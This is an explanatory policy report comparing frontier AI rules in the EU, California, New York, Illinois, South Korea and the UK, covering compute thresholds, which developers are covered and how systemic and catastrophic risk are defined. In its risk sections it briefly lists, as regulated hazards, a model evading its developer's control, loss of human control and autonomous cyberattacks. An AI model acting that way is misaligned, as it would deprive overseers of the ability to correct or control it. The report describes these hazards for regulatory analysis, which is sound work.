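# EU General-Purpose AI Rules Compared with California's SB 53 and Other Frontier AI Regimes

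## The laws and agreements being compared

Frontier AI regulation covers the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, not the far more numerous businesses that build products on those models or use them at work. The European Union, South Korea and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted statutes that cover these developers. The United States has no federal statute on the subject. The United Kingdom has no comparable statute either, but a government institute there tests new models by agreement with their developers. All of these regimes respond to the worry that a very capable model could carry out a serious cyberattack, escape its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon, but they differ considerably in what they require developers to do about it.

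### General-purpose models, training compute and the frontier

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work. The model behind a chatbot may also write software, translate contracts and analyse laboratory data, and other companies can build products on it. The EU AI Act's definition, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR quotes in its overview of these laws, requires a model to display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The US state laws build on a similar term, "foundation model", which means a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

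A developer makes such a model by training it, a process in which computers repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. The laws' thresholds apply to this total, however quickly the developer reaches it. Engineers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which measures how fast a computer runs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, confuses the two when it explains the thresholds.

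The state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A processor performing 10^15 operations per second would take more than 3,000 years to do that many, and ten thousand such processors together would take about four months. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a systemic-risk model and attaches extra safety duties to it.

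Legislators care about what a model can do, which compute measures only indirectly. Compute is a practical measure, though, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can be certain of a model's capabilities until it exists. The text of SB 53, the Californian law, includes similar considerations, as shown in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from AGORA, a public database of AI legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and take into account whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

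The laws single out few companies partly because few can afford to train models at this scale. In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature also said it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It conceded that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and call for further legislation. The legislature also found that the major developers had already begun voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, which are written accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 therefore made an existing industry practice compulsory to a considerable extent. The European drafters likewise intended their strictest rules to cover only 5 to 15 providers at any one time, according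 to *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025).

### The regimes one by one

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 13 June 2024 (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). Much of it concerns AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices, and a separate chapter governs general-purpose models. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act, so earlier copies are partly out of date. Its recitals cover, among other things, high-risk systems, staff training and a ban on AI-generated intimate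 images made without consent.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, accompanies the Act. The AI Office organised the eleven-month drafting process, which thirteen scientists led and to which more than a thousand participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments contributed. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter, which this report calls the EU Code, specifically addresses systemic-risk models. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, compare each model's assessed risks with limits set beforehand, and send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign.

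California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), is a state statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, the year after he vetoed a stricter bill. It was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier models (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). Its main requirement applies to large developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework for catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must also publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower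 than the one Newsom had vetoed.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act repeats most of SB 53's definitions and duties, often word for word, but it requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their safety frameworks. The larger difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will receive the reports and may add reporting and publication requirements by rule.

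Illinois followed with SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It too closely resembles California's law, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither of the other states does. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's requirements on its safety framework and publications, and does not have to judge whether any model is safe, although the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* could suggest that auditors will test the models.

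South Korea's AI Basic Act is a national statute of much wider scope. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it combines support for the domestic AI industry with duties on companies that develop AI or offer it to users. This report includes it because of one provision, which covers systems whose training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree. The operator of such a system must identify, assess and mitigate risks across the system's life cycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

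The United Kingdom relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, often before release, when the developer agrees to give them access. Prović describes the institute as a technical partner to industry that lacks enforcement power. By July 2025 the government had delayed a planned frontier AI bill. In the United States, CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has similar agreements to evaluate models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

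| Regime | Legal form | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU regulation, directly applicable | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| EU Code | Voluntary code for showing compliance with the AI Act | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | State statute | Cal OES; Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | State statute | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
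| Illinois, SB 315 | State statute | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | National statute, with detail in a presidential decree | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| United Kingdom | Agreements with developers, no statutory duty | AISI |

### What binds the developer in each case

These legal forms differ in practice. Suppose, for example, that a large developer tests a new model and finds that it gives useful help with making a dangerous pathogen.

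Under the AI Act, the developer must assess that risk and mitigate it. The statute sets the required result but leaves the method mostly open, and the AI Office can ask whether the mitigation is good enough. Under the state laws, the main question is whether the developer has followed its published safety framework. If the framework provides that a model with this ability will be released only behind certain filters, releasing it without them is a violation. If the framework promised something weaker, the developer has to do only that. In Britain, AISI's testers might well find the same problem and tell the developer, but the test would not create a legal duty to act on their finding.

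A developer cannot satisfy the state laws by promising nothing, because its framework must address ten listed topics, including how it sets its danger thresholds, what mitigations it applies and how it manages risks from its own internal use of a model. The developer may revise the framework, even to lower its standards, but it must publish any materially changed version with a justification within 30 days. Some duties, such as reporting incidents, apply whatever the framework contains. Still, none of the three state laws sets a level of risk that a model may not exceed. If a framework covers the required topics and the developer follows it, a regulator who thinks it too lax has little basis in the statute to object.

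The EU regime is complicated by its use of a voluntary code to apply a binding statute. The Act's duties are broad because its drafters expected the technology to change. European standards bodies would normally supply the technical detail in a harmonised standard, but that can take years, so the Code fills the gap. Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, gives a provider of a systemic-risk model three ways to show compliance. The provider may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. After that, following the standard creates a presumption of conformity, at least for the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

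Meta refused to sign the Code but has the same duties under the Act as signatories such as OpenAI and Google. Like any non-signatory, it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate to fulfil those duties, and Article 55 does not define "adequate". Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office writing in a personal capacity, expects that providers who use their own methods may face closer scrutiny, and reads the Code as a guide to how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. If that is right, the Code will matter even to companies that have rejected it. The Code could also gain more formal weight, because a recital in the Mishcon de Reya copy of the Act provides that the Commission may approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". Under the same recital, the Commission may issue common rules of its own if no adequate code is ready in time.

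"Voluntary" therefore means different things in the EU and the UK. A developer that rejects the EU Code must still meet the AI Act's duties by some other means, while one that turns down a request from AISI breaks no law.

South Korea's statute is closer to the European type because it imposes duties directly and leaves much of the detail to subordinate rules. Unlike in the EU, the government issues those rules, and there is no code for companies to sign.

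### The superseded New York text

Many descriptions of the RAISE Act are out of date. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected in a memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), was printed in January. It repeals the entire article that the June text had added to the state's General Business Law and replaces it with a new one. Developers must follow the new article when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

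The June version covered models that had cost more than $100 million in compute and set its casualty threshold at 100 people. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note that the law firm Skadden published more than three months after Hochul had signed the amendments, still gives both figures as current New York law. The amending bill instead sets the casualty threshold at more than 50 people, as in California, and defines a frontier model by the number of operations, with no condition about cost. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary of the version Hochul signed in March, gives the same definitions. According to CSIS, the June bill had also made third-party evaluation compulsory at an early stage of its passage, but the final Act only requires a large developer to describe its use of third parties and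 disclose how far they were involved.

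## Which developers and models are covered

The EU AI Act, the state laws and South Korea's statute all use training compute to decide whom they cover. The EU classifies models, and every provider of a systemic-risk model has the same extra duties, regardless of the provider's size. The state laws classify developers and base their heaviest duties on revenue as well as compute.

### The EU presumption and its exceptions

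A general-purpose model becomes a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A model that passes 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The July 2026 amendments left this figure unchanged, according to the Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the provision as of 27 July 2026. Article 51 contains no revenue test, so a start-up and Google would have the same duties for the same model.

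Providers of smaller models have lighter duties. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of these requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

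The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. Developers usually know this well before training ends because they have to allocate computing resources in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, for example by showing that the model falls far short of the leading ones despite being trained with a great deal of compute.

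Making this argument does not suspend the duties. The European Commission explains that if it accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but if it rejects the argument, they apply from when the model crossed the threshold. A provider that does nothing while it waits therefore takes a considerable risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. It applies criteria in an annex to the Act, and may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for reassessment after six months, but must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

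### The two tiers in the state laws

The state laws count later training as well as the first training run towards their threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot stay below it by dividing one model's training into stages. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, while reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task.

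A company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is also a large developer if it passes the $500 million revenue test, which includes the revenue of affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it). The revenue need not come from AI, so a laboratory that earns nothing is still a large developer if a big retailer owns it. Investment does not count as revenue, so an independent start-up could spend a billion dollars of its investors' money on training without becoming a large developer.

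| Duty under the state laws | Any frontier developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, basic facts | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about following its safety framework |
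| Refrain from retaliating against risk staff who report dangers (California and Illinois) | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs (New York and Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Commission a yearly independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | No | Yes |

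SB 53 covers frontier developers whether or not their revenue exceeds $500 million. Its definition of a frontier developer has no revenue threshold, and Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that even smaller firms must publish a transparency report. CSIS makes the common error of treating the $500 million figure as a condition for coverage.

The mistake is less serious in practice because SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model and publishes no transparency report breaks the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek a civil penalty against it under SB 53. The general penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same limit.

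The states differ more over territory. New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). SB 53 has no equivalent clause. Neither does the Illinois law, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), although a large developer needs a current disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's limit could help defend the act against a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far a state may burden trade with other states. New York's limit probably changes little for a model that anyone can use online, since somebody in the state will be using it.

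New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. California has no university exemption, so a Californian university that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations could be a frontier developer, and possibly a large frontier developer if its revenue were high enough.

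### When the duties begin

In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies from then on. The engrossed text of Illinois's bill, which predates final passage, does not mention intention. Under that wording, a company partway through its first such run could argue that it is not yet a frontier developer.

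Large developers have further duties when they use frontier models internally, even if they never release them. Their safety frameworks must cover the decision to use a frontier model extensively in-house, and they must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of internal-use risks every three months. A developer must publish the transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer could let AISI test an unreleased model without first publishing a report.

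The EU's rules apply to providers, meaning companies that place a model on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. They can do so through an online service, a download or a finished product. Their duties begin before release. According to METR, the safety requirements bind a company once it expects to use more than 10^25 FLOP on a model that it will deploy in the EU. The European Commission also requires providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

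The European Commission also treats a model as placed on the market when its developer uses it internally for processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Suppose a large developer keeps its strongest model in-house and uses it to write code for the next one. The state laws require the developer to manage the risks of that use and to report any assessment of them. It is less clear whether the EU's duties apply, because the developer could argue that the work is research and not essential to any current product. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

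### Two models and two developers

Developers often estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, a parameter is used in roughly two operations to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to improve the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula includes only these active parameters.

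A hypothetical Model A with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which is above the EU threshold but below the states'. Model B, with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, would use 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

This example considers each model under two hypothetical developers, one with revenue of $2 billion and the other a start-up with revenue of $20 million and no affiliates. Both offer the models in the EU and in all three states, and neither has trained a frontier model before.

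| Model | Developer with $2 billion revenue | Start-up with $20 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A: 3.6 × 10^25 | EU: systemic-risk duties. States: no duties | EU: systemic-risk duties. States: no duties |
| B: 1.2 × 10^26 | EU: systemic-risk duties. States: all duties of a large developer | EU: systemic-risk duties. States: basic duties of a frontier developer |

In the EU, the start-up has every systemic-risk duty for Model B, while in the United States it can publish a short factual report without writing a safety framework. If its revenue passed $500 million in 2027, it would become a large developer in January 2028, even if it had not changed the model.

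The EU's notification can fall due well before training ends. Model A passes 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens, little more than a quarter of the way through its training, and its developer would have known from the plan that it would. Reaching the states' threshold would take another 6.4 × 10^25 operations after the original run, nearly twice as many as the run itself used. That is a lot of fine-tuning, but a developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning could do that much. The formula as used here leaves out this later work, so a developer near either threshold has to keep a fuller count.

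### Changing another company's model

Many companies adapt a model that somebody else trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model in the EU only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Model A and 4 × 10^25 FLOP for Model B. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the rule applies only to these downstream companies. A model that its original provider keeps training legally remains the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue.

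A company that crosses the threshold generally has to document only its own changes. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. That overview gives the threshold for such models as a third of 10^25 FLOP, whereas the European Commission uses a third of the original model's actual compute. For Model B, the two thresholds differ by a factor of twelve. The fixed figure is perhaps most useful to a company that cannot find out how much compute the original took.

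The state laws contain no one-third rule. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on another developer's model are not frontier developers, but the status of a company that fine-tunes one is less certain. If a medical software firm slightly adjusts a downloadable copy of Model B, the adjusted model's training totals more than 10^26 operations, nearly all of them performed by Model B's developer.

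The firm is probably not covered. California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the firm has used very little. Covering it would also burden the kind of small company that California's legislature said it wanted to spare. Illinois's engrossed text supports this reading less, because it refers only to training a frontier model "using computing power" above the threshold.

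### How many models and firms qualify

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. CSIS cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On that count, about eighteen models exceeded the EU threshold of 10^25. The three largest were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so CSIS concluded that the strictest state duties would in practice cover only two companies. Both expected revenue in the billions, so if the count were complete, no developer would fall in the states' lower tier.

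Epoch's top group is almost certainly incomplete, so its figures are best read as a minimum. METR names Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the developers that the state laws govern, yet Epoch's top group includes no model from Google or Anthropic. CSIS describes how Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to a restricted group in April 2026, found thousands of software vulnerabilities.

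The EU total was also expected to rise. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. This forecast counts models, and one provider can have several, so it is not directly comparable with the 5 to 15 providers the drafters had in mind. But a fixed threshold covers more firms as computing becomes cheaper.

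Official lists should eventually replace some of the guesswork about which developers and models are covered. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. None of these lists would show how many smaller frontier developers exist.

### Cheap models with dangerous capabilities

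A threshold based on compute can miss a highly capable model trained with relatively little compute. Newsom made this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, California's stricter bill of 2024. CSIS quotes him as writing that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million, although CSIS notes that the total compute behind it was probably much higher than that figure suggests.

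Developers can make a cheap model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The superseded June text of the RAISE Act covered some distilled models, but the final act does not. CSIS sees some sense in the deletion, because a rule about distillation would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. The revenue test creates a different gap. The start-up with Model B has the same dangerous capabilities to control as its richer rival, but the state laws do not require it to write down how it will do so.

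The EU's designation power is a good way to handle a single unexpectedly capable model, because the Commission can impose the systemic-risk duties on that model without lowering the threshold and capturing hundreds of harmless ones. But the Commission first has to learn what the model can do, and by then the developer may have released it. If the weights are freely downloadable, imposing duties on the developer will not recall the copies. The designation criteria also matter, and refining them does not seem to be a priority for the Commission. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note, lists systemic-risk criteria among the work that the Commission has postponed.

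The same note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to doing so as of April, although experts and EU governments had urged a change. An update would not necessarily help cover models trained with little compute. If the concern is that 10^25 FLOP now covers too many ordinary models, the obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, which would exclude more of the efficient models and make the Commission depend even more on designation.

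No regulator in the three states can designate an individual model. California considered a weaker measure, which would have had the Attorney General report to the legislature on dangers from developers with fewer resources, but dropped it before SB 53 passed. The state relies instead on the Department of Technology's yearly review of the definitions, first due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape the law for years.

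However, the department can only recommend changes to the statute, which the legislature would have to make. The statute favors tests that a developer can apply in advance, which makes the law predictable but makes it hard to cover a model whose abilities surprise everyone, including its developer.

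## Which harms count: systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The laws differ in which harms a covered developer must look for. The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which is broad and has no numerical threshold. The state laws use "catastrophic risk", which they define by a number of casualties, a dollar amount of damage and a short list of causes.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The Act's definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so an unlikely event can be a serious risk if its consequences would be bad enough. A systemic risk must meet three further conditions.

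A systemic risk under the EU rules must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those at the frontier. Ordinary spam would not qualify, because even fairly old models can write it. Which risks qualify changes as the technology advances. If a capability that only the leading models had in 2025 becomes common, a developer could argue that the risk from it is no longer systemic, even though the danger may have grown. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

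The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. This impact can come from the reach of the models, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. On a literal reading, a very widely used model could meet this condition through its reach alone. Damage to people's rights or health is also enough, even without commercial harm. The Act does not specify how many people must be affected, or how many euros lost, for an impact to be significant.

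Finally, the impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the model's developer, the companies that build products on it, and their customers. If a thousand companies build on one model, a flaw in it can reach all their products at once.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create duties, so the list does not itself require providers to check for each risk.

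### The EU Code's list and its search for other risks

Companies that have signed the EU Code have something closer to a checklist. They must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, which include making it much easier for malicious people to develop or use such weapons, or making the weapons much more harmful
- loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
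- cyber offence, which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities
- harmful manipulation, which means enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list the risks that the model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, taking into account past incidents, similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office. They then consider the nature of each risk, including the three conditions in the Act and, for example, whether the risk could materialise faster than anyone could respond or would be impossible to reverse. They also examine its sources, which might include the model's capabilities, a tendency such as discriminatory bias, or the model's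 number of users. Finally, they decide which of the listed risks are systemic.

For the first step, the EU Code gives many examples, including public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and concentration of power. Suppose a signatory suspects that long conversations with its model worsen some users' delusions. It should put this risk on its first list, and a large number of users would be a reason to treat the risk as systemic. But if much weaker models have the same effect, the signatory could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it.

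The second draft of the EU Code listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a fifth compulsory risk, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. In the final version, discrimination is only one of the examples that signatories draw on. MediaLaws objected that the draft's section on systemic risk was ambiguous and left much to the provider's judgement. That objection still applies to the final text, particularly to risks outside the specified four.

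Companies that have not signed do not have to use this list. But Recital 110 mentions CBRN weapons, problems of control, offensive cyber capabilities and disinformation, so a non-signatory would need a good reason to leave out any of the four risks.

### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

The three state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, it is a "foreseeable and material risk" of a very large harm in a single incident, to which a developer would materially contribute by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, and the definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* begins with the same words. Because the definition includes development and storage, a developer must also consider models it has never released.

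None of the laws defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a foreseeable risk is one that a reasonable developer would anticipate, and a material risk is one important enough to affect a decision. These terms exclude far-fetched scenarios but do not set a minimum probability, so a developer that estimated a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of a mass-casualty attack would have to decide for itself whether that risk was material.

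The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage and losses of over $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be intangible, but the laws do not count a fall in the value of shares. If an attack destroyed $300 million of equipment and reduced the victim's stock-market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count.

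The model must also have done one of three things in the incident:

- provided expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The statutes require both a listed cause and a large enough harm, and the list of causes is closed. If a model gave bad medical advice that killed hundreds of people, the harm would be large enough, but the cause would not be on the list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* and its earlier explainer, *California's SB 53*, obscure this point by setting out the casualty and damage figures beside the three causes, as if any one of the four were enough.

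The wording about human oversight in SB 53's definition leaves a considerable gap. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in a hospital network and directs each step of the attack itself. Because the gang supervised the model, the attack seems to fall outside the definition even if more than 50 patients die. The EU Code covers this case because its cyber risk includes making attacks easier for malicious people. The California legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among its concerns in SB 53's findings and directed courts to construe the act liberally. California's Attorney General could use both points to argue for a wider reading, but the definition's wording makes that difficult.

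The laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This would exclude a model's repetition of a textbook passage on how a pathogen spreads, but probably not its help in working out why a particular experiment failed. A developer cannot claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

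### Critical harm in the earlier bills

Older summaries often use the term "critical harm", which the present state laws do not use. It comes from SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which applied it to mass casualties or very large losses from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or crimes that a model committed with little supervision. SB 1047 also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, whereas SB 53's list is closed.

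The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act used the same term. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it required that the harm be a probable consequence of the developer's activities and that the developer's conduct be a substantial factor in causing it. It also would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its whole text with California's (MultiState). The compromise replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and removed the ban on deployment. The final act has a lower casualty threshold than the June version, so it covers some smaller disasters.

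### Four hypothetical cases

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and has a model above both compute thresholds, which it offers in the EU and all three states. The table shows whether the developer must assess the risk of each of four events.

| Event | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| A model runs a campaign to manipulate an election | Yes | No |
| A model carries out an autonomous cyberattack that causes $400 million of damage | Yes | Only if a much larger harm is also a foreseeable and material risk |
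| Many small frauds add up to $2 billion | Probably | Probably not, unless they form a single incident |
| A model gives expert help towards a biological weapon that nobody uses | Yes | Yes |

The election campaign is a clear example of harmful manipulation, so a signatory must assess the risk. A non-signatory might argue that people could already produce propaganda with weaker models, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It would then have to explain why a model that can run an entire campaign adds nothing new. The state laws do not list manipulation as a cause, and a stolen election does not in itself kill people or destroy property. They do list a model escaping its user's control, but even if that had happened here, they would not cover this kind of harm.

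The EU Code sets no minimum amount of damage, so a signatory must assess the risk of any large-scale, sophisticated cyberattack. Under the state laws, the $400 million cyberattack is well below the damage threshold and would count only if it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. However, a developer assesses a risk before it knows how much damage an attack will do. A model that can break into one company's systems without help might well be able to break into a power grid's. If a billion-dollar attack is a foreseeable and material risk, the developer has to assess the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the same tests would probably reveal the danger of the smaller attack.

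If 400,000 people each lost $5,000 to the frauds, the total would be twice the states' damage threshold, and theft by false pretense is on their list. But the laws also require a single incident, which they do not define. If thousands of unrelated criminals each used the model, the frauds would be separate incidents, and the criminals' supervision of the model would probably take them off the list as well. If one unsupervised model planned and ran the entire scheme, a regulator could reasonably call it a single incident. In the EU, a signatory could treat the frauds as harmful manipulation, because the model would be deceiving a large population. Otherwise, it could list them among its other risks as a threat to economic security, one of the EU Code's examples, but it would then have more room to decide that they were not systemic.

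Both definitions cover the danger of a disaster, even when none has occurred, as with the unused weapon. The EU Code expressly refers to designing and developing weapons as well as using them. Under the state laws, the developer must ask whether the model's help creates a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Expert help with a pathogen that could cause an epidemic clearly creates that risk, but help with a small amount of poison intended for one person does not. The forum's summaries, however, would suggest that expert assistance is enough by itself.

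### Arguments for a narrow or a broad definition

A narrow definition makes it easier for a developer to know what to test for. The developer can assign separate teams to biology, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, without having to guess whether a regulator will later consider loneliness or pollution a catastrophic risk. But the states' definition still leaves some uncertainty, despite its numerical thresholds. A developer can count whether more than 50 people were killed or seriously injured only after an incident has happened. Before then, it has to decide which risks are foreseeable and material, and what would count as a single incident.

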